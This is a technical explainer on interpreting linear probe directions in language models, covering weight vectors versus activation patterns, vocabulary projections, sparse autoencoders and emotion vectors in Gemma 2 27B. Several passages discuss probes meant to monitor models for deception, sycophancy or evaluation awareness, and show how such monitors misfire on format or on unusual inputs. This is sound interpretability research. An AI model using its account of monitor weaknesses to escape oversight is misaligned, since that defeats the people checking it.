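# Interpreting a Linear Probe Direction with Vocabulary Projections, Sparse Autoencoder Features and Top-Scoring Examples

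## What a probe direction is and what it leaves unexplained

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal states of a neural network to test whether those states carry a given piece of information. In a language model, the information might be whether a statement is true or whether an answer is deceptive. Probes take little compute to run, so they are attractive for monitoring models in use. Training a probe produces a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers depending on the size of the model. Researchers can easily report how accurately the vector sorts labelled examples, but it is harder to establish what the vector responds to. Most studies don't investigate this. They report the accuracy and discard the learned parameters, as *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) notes.

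### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process the tokens through a stack of layers and keep one vector at each token position. The vector starts as an embedding that the model looks up for the token. Each layer then adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on each position alone (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Here, a hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

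We can't interpret a probe by looking at its individual weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that each layer takes its input from the residual stream through one matrix and adds its output through another. If someone rotated the whole space and adjusted those matrices to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Any meaning in this space therefore belongs to directions rather than individual coordinates, and we learn nothing from a large probe weight on, say, the 417th coordinate.

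### Two ways to compute a direction

A linear probe gives each hidden state x the score w·x + b, where w is a vector of the same dimension as x, w·x is their dot product, and b is a single number. A high score indicates the positive class. Changing b moves the threshold but doesn't change how the examples rank, so everything the probe has learned about how examples differ is in w, the probe direction.

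Two methods for finding w are common. Logistic regression searches for the w and b that make the training labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights, and the resulting w is perpendicular to the boundary between the classes. The difference-of-means method computes w without a search, as the average hidden state of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

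The two recipes sometimes give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity for compassion is 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty in the Qwen model, where the two classes overlap more, it is 0.80. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe one way the directions can differ. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another, and the two are not perpendicular. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference from the unrelated property. This improves classification but moves w away from the truth direction, so the weights that detect a label best may differ from the direction in which hidden states move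 when the label changes.

### The unembedding matrix and the sparse autoencoder

Two other objects can help turn a vector into something readable. The first is the model's unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. After the last layer, the transformer multiplies the hidden state by this matrix to get one score per token, called a logit. A higher logit makes that token a more probable continuation. Each row is therefore a direction in the residual stream, the direction that promotes its token, as Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) put it in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. A vocabulary projection multiplies a probe direction by the same matrix and lists the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

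The other object, a sparse autoencoder, is a separate network that researchers train on a model's hidden states without any labels. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model packs more concepts into its hidden states than there are dimensions by giving them almost-perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to unpack them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. An encoder computes how active each feature is:

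fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder direction, cᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the decoder directions dᵢ of the active features:

x = b + Σ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ + error

Training a sparse autoencoder reduces its reconstruction error while penalising total feature activity, so that only a few features respond to any one token. In the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders, fewer than 300 features responded to each token on average. One of the features responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

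Templeton and colleagues report that their sparse autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. The features therefore leave up to 35% of the variance in an error term. A probe direction could depend heavily on that error term, and a list of features would not show it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of these tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some features do. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, transformers represent the days of the week on a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral.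 The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature without a linear direction doesn't rule out that other features have one.

Lee and colleagues propose that a claim of this kind should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. Their best example is a small GPT model that other researchers trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white stones with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when trained to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone". The model did represent the board linearly, but under a slightly different description from the one the researchers tried first.

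Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture makes linear structure necessary. The unembedding matrix is a linear map, so whatever the model communicates through it must lie in a fixed subspace. To test this, they gave a small transformer a nonlinear output stage and trained it on division in modular arithmetic. The model could reach about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. The argument is reasonable, but their theorem assumes that the concept is linearly decodable, so it cannot show whether deception, for example, is such a concept.

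Training a probe always returns a direction, whether or not the model has a matching one, which makes the direction hard to interpret. For example, if a model represents the weekdays as points on a circle, a probe trained to separate Monday from Thursday would find a direction across that circle, even though the model may have no Monday-to-Thursday axis.

### Why high accuracy does not settle the meaning

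A probe that separates true statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" from false ones such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" may be detecting truth, but it may also be detecting how probable the text is, since "Tokyo" and "Japan" often appear together. On statements of this form, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of .85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. The correlation was −.63 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false even though "France" is the country the model rates most probable as the continuation.

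Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text with no factual content, labelled only by whether its last token was likely or unlikely. These probes accurately separated true from false statements about Spanish vocabulary, where truth and probability correlate at .95. They did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative. Someone who had tested only on the Spanish statements could have concluded that the probes detect truth.

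*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes the general problem, which it calls perfect aliasing. If two labels agree on every training example, fitting a probe to either one is the same computation and gives the same vector, so the training data cannot determine which label the vector represents. The paper demonstrates this with a game in which a model knows a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The two labels are the true bit and the prescribed answer, which always match when the model is answering an ally.

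Jayabahu fitted two probes on Llama-3.1-8B using ally conversations under different system prompts. Both were 100% accurate on the same held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations one had an AUC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so the second probe ranked about 92% of these pairs in the wrong order.

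The same thing happens outside this artificial game, with data that people actually use. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) studied probes that are supposed to detect whether a model is facing a test or a real user. The usual training set contrasts benchmark questions with casual user prompts. A probe trained this way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the casual user prompts as "evaluation". When Devbunova rewrote user prompts in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions, the probe labelled 94.5% of them "evaluation" too, because it had been detecting the format.

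Training on data in which format and label varied independently cut that error to 7.2%, but it left more than one candidate for what the direction represents. All the deployment prompts in the new training set still came from one collection of ChatGPT conversations, and none of the evaluation prompts did, so "comes from that collection" fits the labels as well as "comes from a real user".

A probe can also fail more crudely, by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they assign random labels to words and measure how well a probe learns them. A control task can show that a probe has too much capacity to memorise, but not whether the probe has learned truth or plausibility.

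### Three questions in one

People who ask what a direction means may want to know which inputs raise its score, how it affects the model's output, or what components make it up. Different methods address each question.

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Which inputs raise the score? | Top-activating examples: score a large corpus and read the texts or tokens at the top |
| What does adding the direction do to the output? | Steering: add a multiple of the direction to the hidden states and observe the change. Vocabulary projection gives a quick estimate, and the Jacobian lens refines it by first passing the direction through the average linear effect of the later layers |
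| Which other represented concepts make up the direction? | Sparse autoencoder: express the direction, or its score on a given text, in learned features |

We can use a labelled test set to answer the question about inputs, but only for inputs like those in the set. It provides no evidence about the direction's effect on output. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish whether a representation has formed, meaning that a concept is linearly decodable, from whether later computation uses it.

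Different tests of the same direction can give conflicting results. Galeone and colleagues asked the small model Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and took the difference of means between the two sets of hidden states. The direction separated invented from real with an AUC of 1.000. Adding it made the model refuse less and make up more answers, although one might expect it to make the model more inclined to say that it does not know. The top tokens in its vocabulary projection were a semantic jumble, which they attribute to differences in how the prompts were built. Amplifying a sparse autoencoder feature that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones left refusals unchanged, even at fifty times its original strength.

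A second direction, which Galeone and colleagues built from rows of the unembedding matrix, also separated the two sets almost perfectly. Its cosine similarity with the first was 0.11. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore score equally well on the same test, and an interpretation of one need not hold for the other.

The method used to find a probe direction also affects how much adding that direction changes the model's behavior. Marks and Tegmark added truth directions to the hidden states of LLaMA-2-13B to make it treat false statements as true. They measured the effect on a scale from 0, meaning no effect, to 1, meaning the full gap between false and true. Among probes trained on statements about cities, the logistic-regression direction scored .13 and the difference-of-means direction scored .77, although the two classified about equally well.

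Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception and for high-stakes conversations. Logistic regression detected best on new kinds of data, and the difference of means steered best. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user against the facts, but this is weak evidence because they never steered with the direction that detected sycophancy best.

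Their results also show the need to specify which output is being measured. On the high-stakes conversations, steering strongly shifted the model's yes-or-no answer about whether a conversation was high-stakes, but on new kinds of data it barely changed the replies the model wrote.

Sometimes the same direction both detects a behaviour and controls it. When Gemma 2 2B produces JSON, it wraps the result in code-fence marks. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the unembedding row for the fence mark from the row for an opening brace. The resulting direction distinguished fenced from unfenced output, and adding it removed the fences on every query, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. This is the most favourable case for interpretation, partly because they built the direction from vocabulary rows. A direction they computed for the same behaviour from the hidden states was nearly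 perpendicular to the one that worked.

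## Choosing the vector to interpret: weights or activation pattern

Interpreting a probe's weight vector w can be misleading, because a w that detects a label well can draw on parts of the hidden state that carry no information about the label. Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a surgeon who decides where to cut by looking at a classifier's weights. The surgeon could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue, because a recording channel can have a large weight without picking up the brain process in question.

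Haufe and colleagues distinguish two vectors for any linear classifier. The filter is the weight vector, which turns the data into a score. The activation pattern is the direction in which the data move when the signal changes. An interpretation that is right for one can be wrong for the other, so anyone interpreting a probe has to choose between them first.

### A two-coordinate example

Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates, x = (s + n, n). The signal s is the property that the probe should detect, such as whether a statement is true. The noise n is an unrelated property that also varies, such as how formal the text is. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first leaves s, so the best probe weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equal in size, although the second coordinate contains none of the signal. If s increases by 1 while n stays the same, the state moves by (1, 0),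 which is the activation pattern.

This choice changes the result of a vocabulary projection. Take a vocabulary of four tokens with these rows in the unembedding matrix:

| Unembedding row | Score under the filter (1, −1) | Score under the pattern (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

The token with row (0, −1) ties for first place under the filter and scores zero under the pattern. If n is formality, that token might be a slang word, and someone reading the filter's list could conclude that the truth direction is related to slang.

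The irrelevant coordinate can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in their first coordinate, and the two coordinates are negatively correlated within each class. The first coordinate alone correlates with the label at 0.83 and the second at only 0.04. The optimal classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), and its score correlates with the label at 0.92. The large second weight improves the score by canceling noise in the first coordinate.

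### Converting the weights into a pattern

The conversion uses the covariance matrix Σ, whose entries measure how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Subtract the mean from the hidden states first, so that each coordinate averages zero, and write the probe's score as ŝ = w·x. We want a vector a such that

x = a·ŝ + ε

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with the score, so that a captures everything in x that varies linearly with it. Multiplying both sides by ŝ and averaging over the data removes the remainder and leaves Cov(x, ŝ) = a·Var(ŝ). The left-hand side equals Σw, because ŝ is itself w·x. This gives

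a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

The denominator is a single number, so it changes the length of the pattern but not its direction. In the two-coordinate example, if s and n are independent and each has variance 1, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying Σ by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which is the correct pattern.

There is no need to build Σ, which has almost 17 million entries for a model with 4,096 dimensions. It is enough to compute the probe's score on every example and then take the covariance of each coordinate with that score. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson, 2016), a tutorial for neuroscientists, divides these covariances by the score's variance when comparing patterns from different time points. The same scaling makes sense for comparing patterns across layers.

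The filter and the pattern point the same way for every possible w only if Σ is isotropic, meaning that all coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Otherwise Σ stretches some directions more than others, which turns every vector except the eigenvectors of Σ. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes how to get from the pattern to the filter. If a concept moves the hidden state along a direction v, independently of everything else that varies, the least-squares filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹v. Σ⁻¹ shrinks v along directions where hidden states vary a lot and enlarges it along directions where they vary little, so the filter turns away from v towards the low-variance directions.

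For a two-class probe trained with least squares, the activation pattern is proportional to the difference between the class means. The weights equal Σ⁻¹Cov(x, y), where y is the label, so multiplying them by Σ leaves Cov(x, y), which is proportional to that difference. For logistic regression, the result is approximate. Anyone who still has the labelled examples can therefore subtract one class mean from the other. Multiplying by Σ is useful when the training labels are unavailable, since it needs only the weights and a set of hidden states.

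The activation pattern depends on which hidden states are used to compute Σ. With states from the probe's training data, the pattern describes how states differ between the classes. If the states come from ordinary web text, it describes whatever varies with the probe's score in that text, which could be something other than the class difference.

### How far apart the two vectors are

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated recordings with a known true pattern. They generated 100 datasets with 64 channels each, made of 10% signal, 60% a single distractor and 30% other noise, and trained logistic regression on them. The weights correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44 without a penalty on large weights, and at 0.65 or 0.76 with one, depending on its type. After conversion, the correlations rose to between 0.96 and 0.99. The weights were also large in a region with no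 signal, and consistent enough across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. A weight that reliably differs from zero is therefore not evidence that its coordinate carries the signal.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) made the corresponding measurement for language models in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They recorded hidden states while a model reasoned step by step, then copied each state into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. A state counted as "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and as "failed" if it did not. They trained 150 logistic-regression probes to tell the two apart, one for each of 25 tasks at each of three layers in two models. At the middle of the three layers, the average AUC was 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

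They then compared each probe's weights, its activation pattern and the difference between its class means. They also trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and recorded the lowest cosine similarity between any two versions.

| Median cosine similarity | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Pattern and difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
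| Least similar versions: weights | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Least similar versions: pattern | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Least similar versions: difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A cosine of 0.30 means that the angle between the weight vector and the pattern is about 73 degrees, and that the pattern accounts for only 9% of the weight vector's squared length. In the Qwen model, it accounts for about 5%. A vocabulary projection of these weights would mostly rank tokens by something other than the direction in which the two classes differ.

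Any two versions of a probe share three-quarters of their training data, so an agreement of 0.82 is not very high, and probes trained on separate datasets would probably agree less. The agreement of 0.99 between the pattern and the difference of means is expected, because the algebra makes the two nearly equal. It confirms that the approximation works for logistic regression, but it doesn't show that either vector is the model's own representation of the concept.

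The model also may not use a stable direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a related direction for each task from the averages of its recovering and failed states, and rotated the model's hidden state onto it just before the model answered. Mean accuracy stayed at 46% in the LLaMA model and went from 52% to 50% in the Qwen model. When they built a separate direction for each question, mean accuracy rose to 85% and 86%, respectively.

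### Evidence from changing the network

Vision researchers adopted the same remedy earlier. Their version of a probe direction is the concept activation vector. To find one, they train a linear classifier on a network's activations for images with and without a concept, and usually take the classifier's weights. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) used the activation pattern instead and proved that it equals the difference of means for a yes-or-no label.

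To check the result against a known answer, they added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and extra brightness to X-rays of hands, and measured how each image's activations shifted. They did the same with synthetic birds whose parts they could swap. The pattern matched the true shift better than the weights did in all 13 convolutional layers of one network, while the weights separated the images better. The pattern's closer match is partly built into the test, which defines the true direction as a shift in activations, and a pattern estimates that shift.

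In a more informative experiment, Pahde and colleagues retrained the network with a penalty for relying on the timestamp, using either the weights or the pattern as the timestamp's direction. Before retraining, an attribution method assigned 62% of the relevance for the network's predictions to the timestamp. Retraining reduced that share to between 54% and 60% with the weights of four kinds of classifier, and to 26% with the pattern. In two other networks, however, retraining with the pattern lowered the share by only two or three percentage points.

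Fel and colleagues ran a similar test on pictures in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. They penalised a bird classifier for relying on the background, and measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that it handled worst. Accuracy was only 61% to 63% when they chose the background direction purely for how well it detected the background. Accuracy rose as they moved the direction towards the difference of means, levelled off around there, and fell as it approached the direction of greatest overall variance, so the difference of means is one good choice among many similar ones.

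The two-coordinate example shows why penalising or removing the filter works poorly. Projecting the filter (1, −1) out of x leaves (s/2 + n, s/2 + n). The original probe now scores zero on everything, but each coordinate still contains half of the signal, which a new linear probe can pick up. Projecting out the pattern leaves (0, n), which contains no signal. Fel and colleagues prove that, in general, subtracting a single direction removes all linearly readable information about a concept only if that direction is the pattern. This also fits Marks and Tegmark's steering results, in which the difference of means changed a model's treatment of true and false statements far more than logistic-regression weights did.

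### Practical choices before interpreting

Many researchers standardise hidden states before training a probe, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation σᵢ, so that the penalty on large weights applies equally to all coordinates. The resulting weights apply to the standardised states, but the unembedding matrix works on the original ones, so researchers have to divide each weight by σᵢ before a vocabulary projection. If they use a pattern computed from standardised states, they have to multiply each entry by σᵢ instead. For a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10, mixing up the two corrections causes an error by a factor of 100. A pattern computed from the original states doesn't need rescaling.

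Increasing the strength of the penalty also changes the direction of logistic-regression weights. The weights shrink towards zero and their direction approaches the difference of means, in the coordinates used to train the probe. This may help explain why *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports a cosine of 0.99 between the weights and the difference of means for compassion, while the median for the 150 probes was 0.30 or lower. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose the penalty by performance on held-out questions, which is a sensible default, but the best penalty for detection does not necessarily give the most readable weights. Forcing most weights to zero does not solve this problem because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, a filter with few non-zero weights can extract a signal that is present in many channels. A probe with twenty non-zero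 weights therefore does not show that the model stores the concept in twenty coordinates.

Accuracy gives little help in choosing among neighbouring layers. Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes on the LLaMA model had an average AUC of 0.819 at layer 27, 0.836 at layer 29 and 0.838 at layer 31. The readability of vocabulary projections can change more sharply. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotions at every layer of Gemma 2 27B and found that the projections became legible only around layers 22 to 26 of 46. Hollowell's main analysis used layer 31, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

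The pattern should also come from the same token positions as the probe's inputs. Hollowell averaged hidden states from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. Averaging over a whole text removes much of the variation between individual tokens, so a covariance matrix computed from these averages may give the wrong pattern for a probe that scores single tokens. Probes can also pick up on position. Mehrafarin and Konstas knew that states from early in the reasoning recovered the answer more often, so they trained control probes that could succeed only by exploiting position. Their average AUCs were 0.55 and 0.53, close to the chance level of 0.5, so position explained little of the real probes' performance.

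None of these vectors can be interpreted reliably if the probe is weak. If the score contains a lot of noise, the pattern will also include the directions of that noise. Haufe et al. and Grootswagers et al. both advise caution in interpreting patterns from inaccurate classifiers.

### Removing what also varies in neutral text

The difference of means has a weakness too, because it includes everything that differs between the classes on average. Suppose the true statements in a training set are more formal than the false ones, so that n averages δ higher for them. The difference of means becomes (1 + δ, δ), while the filter (1, −1) still recovers s exactly. Haufe and colleagues warn that a strong artefact can dominate the pattern even if it correlates only weakly with the label.

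One partial remedy uses text that has nothing to do with the concept. Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in their 2026 study of emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Hollowell repeated it on Gemma. Each emotion vector a starts as the mean hidden state over stories about that emotion, minus the mean over all 171 emotions. Hollowell then ran the model on 500 emotionally neutral dialogues and computed the principal components of the hidden states, which are the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. The cleanup takes the largest components u₁ to uₖ that together explain 50% of the variance, and removes them from the vector:

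a′ = a − (u₁·a)u₁ − … − (uₖ·a)uₖ

This removed 18% of the raw variance of the emotion vectors. Hollowell took the 50% threshold from the original study without tuning it.

The cleanup can introduce the same misleading tokens as the filter, as the two-coordinate example shows. In neutral text s is zero, so the hidden states are (n, n) and the only principal component points along (1, 1). Removing it from (1 + δ, δ) leaves (½, −½). This eliminates the difference in formality, but the result points in the same direction as the filter, and the slang token ties for first place again. This can happen because the cleanup and the filter both turn a vector away from directions in which hidden states vary a lot.

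The effect will usually be milder in real hidden states, which have thousands of dimensions. Ranking tokens with both the raw and the cleaned vector is still worthwhile, and any token that appears in only one list is suspect. Neither vector will help if another property matches the label throughout the training data, as question format did in Devbunova's evaluation probes. Detecting that requires new examples in which the property and the label differ, which are used when checking the finished interpretation.

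### When the weights are the right vector

The weights are the right vector to interpret when we want to know what a particular detector responds to. Suppose the filter (1, −1) is deployed as a monitor and applied to an unusual text with hidden state (0, −3). In the training data, a low second coordinate always came with an equally low contribution to the first, but in this text it does not. The monitor gives the text a score of 3, higher than a typical positive example. The pattern (1, 0) gives it a score of zero, so interpreting the pattern would not explain the alarm. A search for the texts that score highest on a probe should therefore use w. An explanation of one text's score should also use w, and the natural method is to split the score into contributions from active features.

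For the same reason, the pattern cannot replace the weights as a detector. In the two-coordinate example, projecting the input onto the pattern gives s + n, while projecting it onto the weights gives s. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend the weights for detecting whether a concept is present in an input.

Sparse autoencoders contain both kinds of vector. As Fel and colleagues explain, a feature's encoder direction acts as a filter and its decoder direction as a pattern. The two can differ considerably, so someone looking for features that resemble a probe should compare the probe's weights with encoder directions and its pattern with decoder directions. The opposite pairings can give a low similarity even when the probe and the feature represent the same concept.

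## Ranking vocabulary tokens with the unembedding matrix

A vocabulary projection is the fastest way to find words associated with a probe direction. It ranks tokens by how well their rows in the unembedding matrix match the direction, and it requires only the direction and the model's weights, with no training or text.

### The calculation and its baseline

Write v for the direction and uₜ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token t. The token's score is

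sₜ = uₜ·v

Adding v to the last hidden state would raise the logits of the tokens at the top of the ranking and lower those at the bottom, leaving aside a normalisation step discussed below. Making v longer doesn't change the ranking, and reversing its sign reverses the ranking. Some models also add a constant to each token's logit. The ranking should exclude these constants because they would favour the same tokens whatever the direction.

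For this ranking, v should be in the residual stream's own coordinates. It should usually be the activation pattern or the difference of means rather than the probe's weights.

Even a meaningless direction has top-ranked tokens, so the scores need a baseline. In Gemma 2 27B, which has 4,608 dimensions and 256,000 tokens, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any one token row averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4608, or about 0.015. The highest of the 256,000 similarities would typically be about 4.5 standard deviations above zero, at a cosine of nearly 0.07. A top token with a cosine of 0.07 is therefore not evidence that the direction is meaningful. A cosine of 0.2 is far beyond chance, although that token would still account for only 4% of the vector's squared length.

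Dot products also depend on the length of each token's row, so tokens with long rows appear at the top or bottom of many unrelated lists. Projecting a hundred random directions will show which tokens these are. A stricter baseline is to shuffle the training labels, fit the probe again and project the result. Unlike a random direction, this one comes from the same hidden states as the real probe, so it shares whatever word-like structure those states have in general.

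### From the logit lens to a single direction

The method comes from the logit lens, which the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. A transformer normally multiplies only its last hidden state by the unembedding matrix. nostalgebraist did the same with hidden states from the middle of GPT-2, a 48-layer model, and found that many of them decoded into sensible guesses about the next token. After "model with 175", for example, the model's early guess was "million", which is the right kind of word, although the text continued with "billion". Hidden states from the earliest layers sometimes decoded into nonsense.

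A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still carry out the same computation, in which case the lens would return nonsense at every layer except the last. *interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why models tend not to do this. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use across layers. Training also usually penalises large weights, which encourages a model to spread a change over many small steps.

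The lens can also miss information the model has. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to "when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word appeared in the lens only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the word in the earlier layers, in a form the lens didn't detect.

The token ranking for a probe direction is harder to check than the one for a hidden state. A hidden state comes from a particular text, so the lens turns it into a prediction that we can compare with the model's final output or the actual next word. A probe direction is a difference between states, so its scores are changes in logits, and there is no correct next token to compare them with. But taking a difference also removes much of what the states have in common. A hidden state in the middle of a sad story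 might decode to "the" because that is the likely next word, while a direction for sadness could still rank "loneliness" first.

### Emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B

The study of emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B is a good test case because we know what each vector should mean. Sofroniew and colleagues had published token lists for twelve of their emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Hollowell made the same twelve lists for Gemma at layer 31, using the plain projection uₜ·v. The quality varied a lot:

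| Emotion | Five highest tokens |
|---|---|
| Proud | proud, proudly, prou, proudest, beaming |
| Nervous | Anxiety, nervousness, nervously, Anxiety, anxiety |
| Afraid | panic, panic, paranoia, Panic, Panic |
| Loving | goofy, tenderness, 忽, corações, licate |
| Guilty | guilt, carteles, irée, 졍, etl |

The repeated entries are separate tokens, since a vocabulary can hold the same word with and without a leading space. The five tokens listed for Nervous are therefore variants of only two words. Merging variants before counting relevant tokens avoids overstating how good a list is.

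Some of the noise comes from Gemma's multilingual vocabulary. The stories were in English, but the list for Loving includes "corações", Portuguese for "hearts", which fits the emotion. Other entries have no obvious connection, such as "irée", a French word ending, and an uncommon Korean syllable in the list for Guilty. Claude's list for Guilty was much cleaner: guilt, conscience, guilty, shame, blamed. Gemma's lists stayed on topic most consistently for anger, fear, anxiety, sadness and desperation, and least consistently for inspired, loving and calm.

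The lowest-ranked tokens were less useful. The five lowest for Nervous include "smiles", which suggests an opposite emotion, but the other four are "isier", "olhos", "exhausted" and "anyan". "Smiles" is also among the five lowest for Angry and Surprised, so its position may have more to do with the token itself or how the vectors were built than with any one emotion. Hollowell does not interpret the lowest tokens row by row.

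The clean lists are fairly strong evidence, partly because none of the 300 stories checked contained the name of its own emotion or an obvious variant. "Proud" therefore doesn't top its list merely because the stories kept repeating it. Hollowell reports no random-direction baseline for the token lists. This hardly matters for a row like Proud, since a random direction would almost never rank four forms of the same word in its top five, but a baseline is necessary for judging rows with only one relevant token in five.

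### Why the final normalisation can spoil a list

Before multiplying by the unembedding matrix, Gemma normalises the last hidden state. It divides the state h by its root-mean-square size, rms(h), and then multiplies each coordinate i by a learned number, the gain gᵢ. It seems natural to do the same to a probe direction, which gives

vᵢ → gᵢ·vᵢ / rms(v)

The denominator is one number for the whole vector, so it can't change the order of the tokens. Any change in the list must come from the gains, which reach about 82 in Gemma 2 27B.

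Suppose v = (10, 1), with gains of 1 and 82. Token A has the row (1, 0) and token B has the row (0, 1). The plain projection scores A at 10 and B at 1. With the gains, A still scores 10 but B scores 82, so the small second entry of v, which could easily be noise, decides the ranking.

When Hollowell applied the normalisation to the emotion vectors, the list for Angry stayed clean and the one for Calm arguably improved. But "guilt" dropped out of the top five for Guilty, the list for Sad filled with word fragments, and the lists for Afraid and Surprised began with unrelated fragments. Hollowell's explanation is that a real hidden state has baseline variation that limits the effect of the large gains, while a difference of means lacks it.

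This doesn't make the gains irrelevant, because the model does apply them on its way to an output. For a small change v to the last hidden state, the normalised state changes by approximately

gᵢ·(vᵢ − (ĥ·v)ĥᵢ) / rms(h)

where ĥ is h scaled to length 1. So the gains belong in the calculation if v comes from the last layer and the question is what adding it would do. A vector from layer 31 still has more than a dozen layers to pass through, and it may have large entries in coordinates that the last hidden state keeps small. For such a vector, Hollowell recommends the plain projection, which measures how closely it matches each token's direction.

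The damage also seems to depend on the model. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the final normalisation and then the unembedding matrix to emotion vectors in three models that process text and images. Most of the resulting token lists were readable. For a vector built from happy stories, the four highest tokens at layer 24 of Qwen3-VL were "joyful", "playful", "mischief" and "delighted". Ministral-3 gave messier results, such as "impot", "fuck", "throw" and "aim" for anger. All of these lists were made with the normalisation, so they show that it doesn't always ruin a list, but they don't show whether the plain projection would have given better results.

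It is easy to apply the gains by accident because TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models, multiplies them into the unembedding matrix by default when it loads a model. Computing uₜ·v from that matrix then includes the gains. Hollowell avoided this by loading the weights without processing. Gemma 2 also stores each gain minus 1, so a stored value of −0.9 means a gain of 0.1. The model's architecture shows whether the gains are stored this way. Researchers sometimes check instead whether the stored values average about zero, but that test fails here because the final gains are so large. It is also worth comparing the loaded matrix with the released weights, and producing the list both with and without the gains.

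### Choosing a layer where the lists are readable

A list of five tokens can't show gradual improvement, so Hollowell also ranked each of the 171 emotions' own words among all 256,000 tokens and compared the median rank across layers. The median was about 20,200 at layer 21 and 23,700 at layer 22, but 5,400 at layer 23 and 3,900 at layer 24. These ranks were computed with the final normalisation, unlike the lists in the table, so they may not identify the layer at which the plain projection becomes readable.

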